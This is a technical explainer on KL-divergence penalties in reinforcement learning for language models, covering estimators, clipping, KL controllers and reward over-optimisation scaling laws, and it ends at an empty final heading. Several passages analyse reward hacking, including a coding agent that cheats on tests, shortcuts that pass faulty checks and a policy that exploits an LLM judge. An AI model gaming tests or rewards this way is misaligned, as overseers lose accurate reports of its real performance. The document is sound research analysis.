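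By contrast, *ReToolSQL*, which appeared two months later, reports a benefit from a KL penalty. In its experiments with Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, a policy trained without the penalty soon lost entropy, meaning that its responses became less varied, and its accuracy stopped improving. Another run used a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, then removed the penalty by setting β to zero. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept rising well after the first run had levelled off. This comparison covers two training runs on one model, and the benefit came from preserving exploration, so it provides little evidence about errors in the reward.

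### Pass-or-fail rewards

A pass-or-fail reward limits drift in a way that a learned score does not. Suppose the reference policy passes the check on a given prompt with probability p. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with the failures removed. Passing responses keep their relative probabilities because the optimum preserves the reference distribution within each level of reward, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* notes. The drift of this policy is exactly ln(1/p), or 1.6 nats if the reference passes one time in five and 4.6 nats if it passes one time in a hundred. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, drift grows without limit as β shrinks, because a higher score is always possible.

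The cap also limits the effect of mistakes. Suppose a model solves a task properly in 20% of attempts and uses a shortcut to pass a faulty check in another 5%. With the failures removed, 80% of responses are proper solutions and 20% are shortcuts. Shortcuts have become more common, but proper solutions still outnumber them four to one, because a shortcut gets no more reward than a proper solution. A learned reward model could score the shortcut higher, and a small enough β would then make nearly every response a shortcut.

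This calculation describes the limit as the penalty approaches zero. At exactly β = 0, every policy that always passes scores equally well, including one that uses only shortcuts. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective no longer refers to the base model, "opening the door to catastrophic forgetting", the loss of abilities the model already had.

Faulty checks are common. Ivison's group used a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to review the 14,601 tasks they had generated. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as giving the answer away. Only 7.7% had no problem. These classifications come from a single model, but the team also trained on repaired tasks to see whether the repairs helped. On Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of terminal tasks, their 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% before training,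 59.8% after training on the original tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired ones. Training with no KL penalty therefore improved the model even when most of the checks were flawed.

Lambert concludes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The terminal results fit that view, but they don't justify setting β to zero when the reward is a learned score with no upper limit. Developers also can't repair a reward model by reading each check and tightening it, as Ivison's group did with their tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still includes the KL penalty in its account of RLHF, on the grounds that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

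### Long runs with tools

Tool use changed which kind of drift causes trouble. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and developers usually generate its attempts on one system and train on another. The two systems calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training also continues while long attempts are under way, and the terminal recipe allowed the policy to be up to four steps ahead of the version that produced the samples. According to Lambert, those experiments showed no instability below 5 turns, but instability increased past 10.

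Penalizing distance from the reference policy is a poor way to correct for samples generated by a different version of the policy, because the policy can be close to the reference and still differ from that version. Ivison's group instead used DPPO, which estimates how much a token's probability has changed between sampling and training, and leaves the token out of the update if the change is too large. Lambert says GLM-5 and Kimi use their own versions of this idea. Leaving out these tokens protects the quality of each update but does nothing to keep the policy near its starting point.

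### RL's Razor

Policies may stay fairly close to their starting point even when the objective doesn't require it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. On tests of unrelated abilities, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their earlier skills, while supervised models with similar performance on the new task had lost a good deal.

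Forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, where training could run to convergence, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, it explained 71%. Shenfeld's group measured KL in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, averaging over the original model's responses. The RLHF order did almost as well in the image experiment, at 93%. The small difference makes sense, since forgetting means no longer doing things the original model did, and the RLHF order penalizes that only lightly.

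To find out why reinforcement learning drifted less, the researchers separately varied whether the model learned from its own samples and whether it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. Only learning from its own samples reduced the drift. A model trained this way reinforces responses it already gives fairly often, whereas supervised examples can move it arbitrarily far from its original behaviour. When the researchers constructed supervised labels as close as possible to the original model's behaviour, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

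They also prove a theorem for pass-or-fail rewards. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training without a penalty converges to the policy closest in KL to the starting policy, among all policies that always pass. If the model can represent every distribution, this is the starting policy with its failures removed, which is also the limit of training with a KL penalty as the penalty shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the set of possible policies is convex. That isn't true for neural networks, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

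InstructGPT's benchmark results are at least compatible with this. On SQuAD, with a few examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9, the supervised model 46.6 and the model trained with PPO 48.1, so most of the loss had already appeared in the supervised model. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised model had trained for 16 epochs, while PPO started from a version trained for two. On DROP, the PPO model scored lowest of the three.

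RL's Razor supports dropping the penalty only under conditions like those of its experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study training on samples from an older version of the policy, as the long-running agent recipes do, and they say the pattern remains untested in the largest models. Their theorem also does not carry over to a learned reward with no top score, because there is then no set of passing policies to stop at. Even with a pass/fail check, the passing policy closest to the starting model can still use shortcuts to pass some of the time.

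### Safety without the anchor

A model can forget its safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained five models of different sizes to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems without a KL penalty. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models drifted from their safety-trained versions, although larger models lost less. When the drift reached about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness dropped sharply in all five.

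They propose preparing for the drift during the first stage of training, by maximising the lowest expected reward that any later drift of up to K nats could produce. For small K, this is approximately the mean reward minus σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the trained policy. This is the Gaussian formula for the gain from drift with the sign reversed. The method therefore favours policies whose responses score about equally well. It also keeps the usual penalty for drift from the reference policy.

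It is less clear how much the KL penalty did to prevent reward hacking. The penalty adds up token-by-token differences from the reference policy, and these can be small even when a response follows a bad plan. Suppose a coding agent faces a task it cannot solve, and the reference policy would cheat on the tests in 1% of attempts. A policy that always cheats, but otherwise writes just as the reference would when cheating, has drifted only 4.6 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points, while passing the tests earns 1. The penalty would not stop the cheating, which suggests that developers lose little protection by removing it.

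The penalty is more effective against strategies that the reference policy would almost never produce. If the reference gave an exploit a probability of one in 10²⁰, a policy that adopted it would drift by 46 nats and incur a penalty of 2.3 points, more than the reward it would gain. Without a penalty, the main obstacle is that the policy has to sample the exploit before training can reinforce it. It would not do that directly from the reference, but it could get there through a series of intermediate strategies, each common enough under the current policy to be sampled and rewarded. Limits on individual updates would allow each of these steps.

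## How sampled and clipped KL estimates weaken the limit

Trainers use the KL estimate computed from sampled responses both to measure how far the policy has drifted and, through its gradient, to pull the policy back towards the reference. An estimator that measures drift accurately can still have a gradient that is useless for reducing it.

### Three estimators

John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described three estimators in a blog post, and much RLHF code uses one of them. For a response y sampled from the policy, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

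$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

The average of k1 over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. A single k1 value can be negative, although the divergence never is. k2 is half the square of k1. k3 is k1 plus the term ρ − 1, which averages zero over the policy's responses and ensures that k3 is never negative.

In the earlier two-response example, the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.368 nats.

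| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too low. Many trainers prefer k3 because it is supposed to be less noisy than k1, and it is when the two models are close. If the policy's probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the standard deviation of k3 would be about 150 times smaller than that of k1. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is slightly larger. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, warn that k3 can even have infinite variance when the tails of the two distributions differ enough.

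### The gradient of an estimate

The policy's probabilities appear in the formula for KL and also determine which responses the trainer samples. Software that automatically differentiates a sampled estimate accounts only for the formula. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) worked out how this affects each estimator when a trainer adds that estimator to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

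Differentiating the k1 estimate removes the reference probability, which is a constant, and leaves only the gradient of log π(y). This gradient averages exactly zero over the policy's own responses, so the term adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. When Tang and Munos tried to reduce KL this way in a toy problem with 100 possible responses, KL increased.

Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref) times the gradient of log π(y), which averages to the correct gradient of the drift, even though k2 is the only one of the estimators whose value is biased. Liu and colleagues present this result as new, but Tang and Munos had published it four months earlier.

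k3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models swapped. Most RLHF papers call this forward KL and call the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), reverse KL. (Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the swapped version.) Forward KL is large when the policy abandons responses that the reference often gives, and fairly small when it takes up something the reference almost never does. The usual penalty has the opposite priorities.

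The swap also changes the optimal policy. Tang and Munos give the new optimum as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example, with rewards of 1.1 and 0 and β = 0.5, this policy gives A a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.90, so here the forward penalty is the stricter one.

A forward KL penalty restrains a rare exploit far less than the usual penalty does. In a hypothetical case, the reference model produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses, the reward model gives the exploit 1 point and everything else 0, and β is 0.2. If training reaches the optimum, the usual penalty holds the exploit to 1.5% of responses, with a drift of 0.06 nats. The forward penalty lets it grow to 80%, with a drift of 6.9 nats. Forward KL penalizes this change only lightly because the other responses become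 just five times rarer.

Liu and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of the coefficient that multiplies the gradient of log π(y). If a response is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the coefficient should be 6.9, but with k3 in the loss it is 0.999 and can never exceed 1.

### In the reward or in the loss

The InstructGPT team subtracted βk1 from the reward. The trainer doesn't differentiate this estimate, so the penalty acts by making some sampled responses less rewarding than others. This covers the part of the gradient that comes from sampling. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, instead puts k3 in the loss, which covers the part that comes from differentiating the estimator's formula.

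The table below shows the resulting gradients with respect to the log-odds of A in the two-response example, averaged over the policy's own samples. A positive number means training moves the policy back towards the reference. The correct value is 0.198.

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

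Using k3 in the reward gives the correction the wrong sign. B is already too rare under the policy, and k1 corrects this by giving B a negative penalty, which acts as a bonus. k3 can't be negative, and it is larger for B than for A, so subtracting it from the reward makes B even rarer.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. The value is unbiased, and so is the gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

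### Experiments with four placements

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reward came from checking the final answer, so the experiments measure stability and accuracy but can't show how well each version restrains a policy when the reward model is faulty.

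With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β on both models. The wrong sign in the example above would cause this, although Shah and colleagues suggest the cause is high bias and variance. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at two of the four values (the paper's text and a figure caption give different pairs). The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected from the theory. Liu's group had also found almost indistinguishable training curves with k1 in the loss and with no KL term, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and β = 0.5.

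The other two placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably. These are Qwen's scores, in per cent, on a mathematics test and on three college science tests unrelated to the training problems:

| Placement | β | MATH500 | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 0.05 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| k3 in loss | 0.05 | 61.3 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
| k1 in reward | 0.1 | 61.4 | 41.9 | 35.3 | 51.7 |
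| k3 in loss | 0.1 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 28.6 | 42.5 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients produce better models. At equal β, k1 in the reward wins every comparison on both Qwen and Llama. But the two middle rows of the table are nearly the same. For Qwen, moving from k1 in the reward to k3 in the loss had about the same effect as doubling β, and a higher β lowered the scores under either method. Much of the gap could therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its bias. Llama fits this explanation less well, since k1 in the reward at β = 0.1 still scored 46.2% on MATH500, against 41.9% for k3 in the loss at β = 0.05.

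Comparing the methods at equal drift would be more conclusive than comparing them at equal β. Tang and Munos compared them at equal drift with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of problem, and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards. They suspect this is because the policy stayed close to the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

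Another test by Shah's group gives better evidence that the bias itself matters. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss makes the gradient correct, as the earlier table shows. With this setup at β = 0.1, Qwen trained stably for 150 steps and scored 59% in biology, compared with 44% when k3 was in the loss alone. Training had failed when k3 was in the reward alone.

### Samples from an older policy

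These results assume that the samples come from the current policy. When trainers make several updates from one batch, or let sampling lag behind training as in the tool-use recipes, the average has the wrong weights.

Suppose the policy in the two-response example now gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, but the samples come from an earlier version that gave A 0.7 and B 0.3. Averaging over those samples gives −0.07 nats for k1 and 0.82 for k3, while the true drift is 0.37. Multiplying each sample's value by the ratio of its current probability to its old one (importance weighting) corrects both averages.

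PPO multiplies the reward term for each token by an importance ratio, with clipping, so a KL penalty in the reward is weighted and clipped the same way. A KL penalty in the loss needs its own importance weights, which Liu and colleagues say implementations have always left out.

The omission is particularly bad for k1 in the loss. Minimising it lowers the probability of whatever the older policy sampled, and with stale samples the effect no longer averages to zero. In the example, it pushes A above 0.9, further from both the older version and the reference. This may be why Qwen collapsed at every β when Shah's group made four updates per batch with k1 in the loss. With k1 in the reward, training stayed stable under the same conditions.

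The k3 gradient can be corrected by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio and differentiating the whole product, including the ratio. The sampling distribution is then fixed, so differentiating the formula captures the whole gradient. This helps even with fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1 but its gradient supplies the part that k3 in the loss lacks, changing 0.400 in the example to 0.198. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each version of KL needs for an exact gradient. Shah and colleagues point out that weights for individual tokens correct only the token-level gradient, and they leave the sequence-level version to future work.

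Even a biased KL penalty can help keep training stable when sampling lags behind it. Shah's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles, with a long sampling lag and a KL coefficient β of only 0.005. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although neither gradient is exact under those conditions. This is evidence against dropping the penalty altogether, as the recipes for tool-using models have done, but those recipes have other safeguards against stale samples that these runs may have lacked.

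### Tokens and sequences

The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KL at each token. A per-token target like the one in Pixelis therefore allows more total drift in longer responses. Averaging over tokens can also make a single important change look small. The coding agent described earlier always cheats where the reference would cheat 1% of the time. That is a drift of 4.6 nats, but only 0.0046 nats per token over a 1,000-token response.

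A loss that adds up separate token-level KL terms also gives an incomplete gradient, because it ignores how the choice of an early token affects later drift. Suppose the policy and the reference both assign probability 0.5 to each of two opening words, A and B, and the policy then drifts 5 nats after A and not at all after B. The KL of the sequence is 2.5 nats, and making A less likely would reduce it. But the token-level loss has no gradient at the opening word, because the two models assign the same probabilities there.

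Tang and Munos therefore call the gradient of a token-level loss partial at best. With k3, it isn't even a partial gradient of a known sequence-level divergence, because the terms are forward KL while the preceding text comes from the policy. Subtracting the summed k1 from the reward does account for later tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward is equivalent to k2 in the loss when the whole response is treated as a single choice. The equivalence fails if k2 is applied token by token.

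These differences matter most when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos showed this by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using KL alone. The correct token-level gradient reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the sequence-level gradient did so faster. Token-level k3 in the loss made little progress, so it is a poor safeguard against large drift even though it works near the reference.

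### Clipped log-ratios

Some trainers also clip the log-ratio, k1, to keep rare extreme samples from destabilising training. AlpacaFarm, an open-source RLHF framework, replaces negative values with zero. According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), this reduces variance but biases the estimate. In the two-response example, it raises the average from 0.37 to 0.53 nats, which would make the penalty look stronger to someone monitoring the KL. But when the term is in the reward, the pull towards the reference falls from 0.198 to 0.053, because B no longer gets its bonus.

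Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse clipping on both sides, so that every log-ratio ℓ lies between −τ and τ. They assume rewards between 0 and 1. Each sampled response then contributes a reward minus a penalty that lies in a range of width 1 + 2βτ, and their bound on the sampling error is proportional to this width. It shrinks as the trainer samples more prompts and responses. Clipping also adds a bias of at most

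$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

which is β times the average amount that clipping removes. The number of samples doesn't appear in this expression, so more data does not reduce the bias.

In a hypothetical example, the policy gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, while the reference gives A 0.01 and B 0.99. The log-ratios are 4.60 for A and −4.60 for B, and the true KL is 4.50 nats. Clipping at τ = 2 changes the log-ratios to 2 and −2, so the estimated KL converges to 1.96 nats as the number of samples grows.

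Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that minimises the sum of the two errors in their bound. The fraction of responses it clips depends on the sample size and the required confidence, but not on β. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each and 95% confidence, the fraction is about 14%. With 100 times as many prompts, it is 1.4%.

The rule is designed to estimate a given policy's objective accurately. Using it to set a training penalty would be risky, because the responses with the largest log-ratios are often those where the policy has drifted most. If a new exploit made up 10% of the responses, a threshold that clipped 14% could clip every instance of it.

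Clipping the log-ratio of the whole response at τ also caps the penalty at βτ, however improbable the response was under the reference. The earlier exploit earns 1 point and has a reference probability of one in 10²⁰. At β = 0.05, the full penalty of 2.3 points was enough to deter it, but with τ = 10 the penalty is at most 0.5 points, less than the exploit earns.

### A controller with a wrong measurement

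A controller that holds a target KL adjusts β using only the measured KL. Suppose the target in the clipping example is 3 nats. The true KL is 4.50, so Ziegler's controller should raise β by its maximum of 2% per update. But the measured KL is 1.96, so it lowers β by 2% instead. The policy can then drift further, but the measured KL can never exceed 2, so β keeps falling, halving about every 34 updates for as long as the run lasts. Any clipping threshold below the target drives β toward zero in this way.

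A trainer can avoid this by clipping the KL term only in the objective and giving the controller the unclipped average. The choice of estimator still matters. For the same pair of models, k2 averages 10.6 nats, more than twice the true value, so a controller using it would raise β even if the target were 8. k3 is right on average but depends heavily on whether a rare B turns up. Just over half of all batches of 64 responses contain no B, and k3 averages 3.61 in those batches. One B raises the average to 5.01. With a target of 4 nats, the controller would lower β after a batch with no B and raise it after a batch with one, though the policy was the same in both. k1, the simplest estimator, varies much less than k3, averaging 4.60 with no B and 4.45 with one.

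## Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements of over-optimisation

A trainer who measures drift correctly still has to decide how much to allow. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of how true reward changes as a language model moves away from its reference policy. Their models are from the GPT-3 generation, but later work mostly builds on their method and curves.

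### The gold-model method

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because every point on a curve takes many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its scores as the true reward. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. They normalised the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the variance was one.

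They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. They used no KL penalty with PPO except in one experiment. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so its weights never change. Best-of-n drifts by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n they tried. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to lower it.

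One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model's scores can be odd too. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

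Researchers still use the method. For example, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used it to test their training algorithm SignCert-PO in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\ln d)$$

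Each proxy has its own fitted α and β′, and the values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. β′ describes how badly a proxy misleads the policy as drift grows. It is unrelated to the KL coefficient β, which was zero in these runs.

If β′ were zero, the true reward would keep rising in proportion to √KL, as it does in the Gaussian example, where α would be √2 times the correlation between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues similarly interpret noise in the proxy as lowering α, and β′ as mostly reflecting failures on unfamiliar text. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the proxy's training data. They also saw the true reward fall while the proxy reward rose. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause this, so the simple noise model used in earlier sections is incomplete. In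 the comments on leogao's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the forum post that announced the paper, one commenter doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. The reply was that some kinds of noise do separate, but that "the rest is a bit blurry".

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning curve empirically. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong very close to that point, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

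### The peak

To find where true reward peaks in reinforcement learning, set the derivative of the second formula to zero. This gives α − β′ ln d − β′ = 0, and therefore

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta'-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=e^{2\alpha/\beta'-2},\qquad R^*=\beta' d^*$$

The formula returns to zero at d = e·d*, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak and the policy has lost everything it gained. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β′), and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL.

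In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β′ fell as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Small changes in β′ move the peak a long way because β′ appears in an exponent. The table illustrates this with invented values, holding α at 0.7.

| β′ | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain in true reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) |
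|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 | 1.1 | 106 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 1.5 | 270 |
| 0.20 | 148 | 2.4 | 1,097 |

Lowering β′ from 0.25 to 0.20 quadruples the drift at which the policy should stop, and the best attainable gain rises by about 60%.

Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on two policy sizes.

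### More comparisons

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons didn't help. Random guessing gives a held-out loss of 0.693. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The researchers also suspected that two proxies with equal held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. If this held generally, held-out loss would be an easy way to estimate a proxy's error.

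Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing law. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a drift of at most K nats, they prove, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, this is the gain from the Gaussian example. The other term comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), the data cannot support any further gain.

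A useful KL budget therefore grows very slowly with data. Doubling the comparisons adds ln 2, or 0.7 nats. A 500-fold increase adds 6.2.

Aouad's group tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √(ln M) closely. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance and ln M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to distinguish them, but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

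The group selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy and never trained a policy with reinforcement learning. PPO uses KL much less efficiently, so its KL budget may grow by a different number of nats. The theory also explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. To show that a policy can come near the bound, the proof uses a proxy that gives the best possible estimate of true reward from the data. With that proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward, and more drift never does harm.

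### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues repeated the PPO runs with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a higher coefficient, the policy settled at a smaller drift. But when they plotted gold score against KL, the curves for all the coefficients overlapped, so a penalised policy scored no better at a given drift than an unpenalised one. They concluded that the penalty acted much like early stopping, and that a trainer could get the same results without it by ending the run sooner.

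The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory of the optimal policy predicts, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward available for its amount of drift. In this experiment the extra proxy reward brought no measurable increase in true reward, so on average it was all reward-model error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that a policy confined to a smaller KL region is still maximising the wrong objective.

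On the forum, leogao guessed that penalised runs go wrong because they take many more steps to reach the same KL. A commenter pointed out that the result must stop holding as the proxy improves, because if the proxy and gold model agreed, extra proxy reward would be extra true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. The forum replies describe it as less certain than the paper's other results. The team had seen settings without this behaviour, although it had also seen the same behaviour in other environments. Even the runs without a penalty were restrained, because PPO limits the size of each update and so slows the drift. That indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

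In every run, KL also rose more or less steadily until it levelled off. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a policy that overshoots the peak in true reward would regain the lost reward if a controller then lowered its KL.

### Later tests of the penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up using open models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. Most of their PPO runs stayed below 150 nats. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty prevented over-optimisation only at β = 0.2, and the final gold score was then significantly lower. A penalty large enough to stop the policy well before its gold score peaks would produce this result, so it is consistent with the 2022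 finding.

Lambert disagrees with that finding in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook. He writes that a higher KL penalty "will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", but gives no data.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence against the early-stopping account in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm's instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results. They tuned the penalty for each model size and stopped every run early, with or without a penalty, based on its training win rate. If the penalty did nothing more than early stopping, the last two columns below should be about equal.

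| Model size | Win rate before RL | After RL, no penalty | After RL, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Runs with the penalty did better at every size. These figures don't compare policies at equal KL, so they can't show directly that the penalty improved the true reward available for a given drift. Ackermann's group also repeated the whole pipeline for only one of the three sizes. Even so, early stopping alone did not match the penalty. A difference in algorithm may explain the conflict with the 2022 result. Ackermann's group made a single update from each batch, without PPO's clipping, so their unpenalised runs lacked the restraint that Gao's had.

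The same paper reports a way of using the penalty that does improve on the ordinary penalty's frontier of gold score against drift from the original model. In a gold-model experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the group replaced the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this only weakens the penalty, because the optimum after i rounds at coefficient β is the same as after one round at β/i. In practice, no fixed coefficient could match the resets. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against the dataset's reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but for the strongest of the four models they made no real difference (82.5% without and 82.0% with).

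Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to the long stretch of training after each reset, during which the policy settles in regions where small changes to its weights hardly affect the proxy reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate there. Whether or not that explanation is right, two policies at the same KL can differ in true reward depending on how they were trained. Similarly, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a method that tracks where the reward model has training data avoided over-optimisation at distances where a plain KL penalty had already failed.

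Whether the penalty helps also depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann's group trained models on school mathematics with two kinds of reward. When a small language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without a penalty learned to exploit the judge. Its real accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 55.5% for the same model trained with the penalty. When a program checked the answers, the penalty made almost no difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model and lowered the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2%.

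### Retraining the reward model

Trainers can also collect fresh comparisons from the drifted policy and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to calculate the effect of splitting a run of distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new proxy. Assuming that distances add up and that α and β′ stay the same, they found that the final gold score rises by β′d ln k. Taken literally, this means that k rounds can produce k times the peak gain of one round, with no limit as k grows.

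In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran repeated rounds of RLHF on AlpacaFarm. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But the gains shrink over successive rounds, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), so the assumption of constant coefficients is too optimistic.

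### Choosing a target KL

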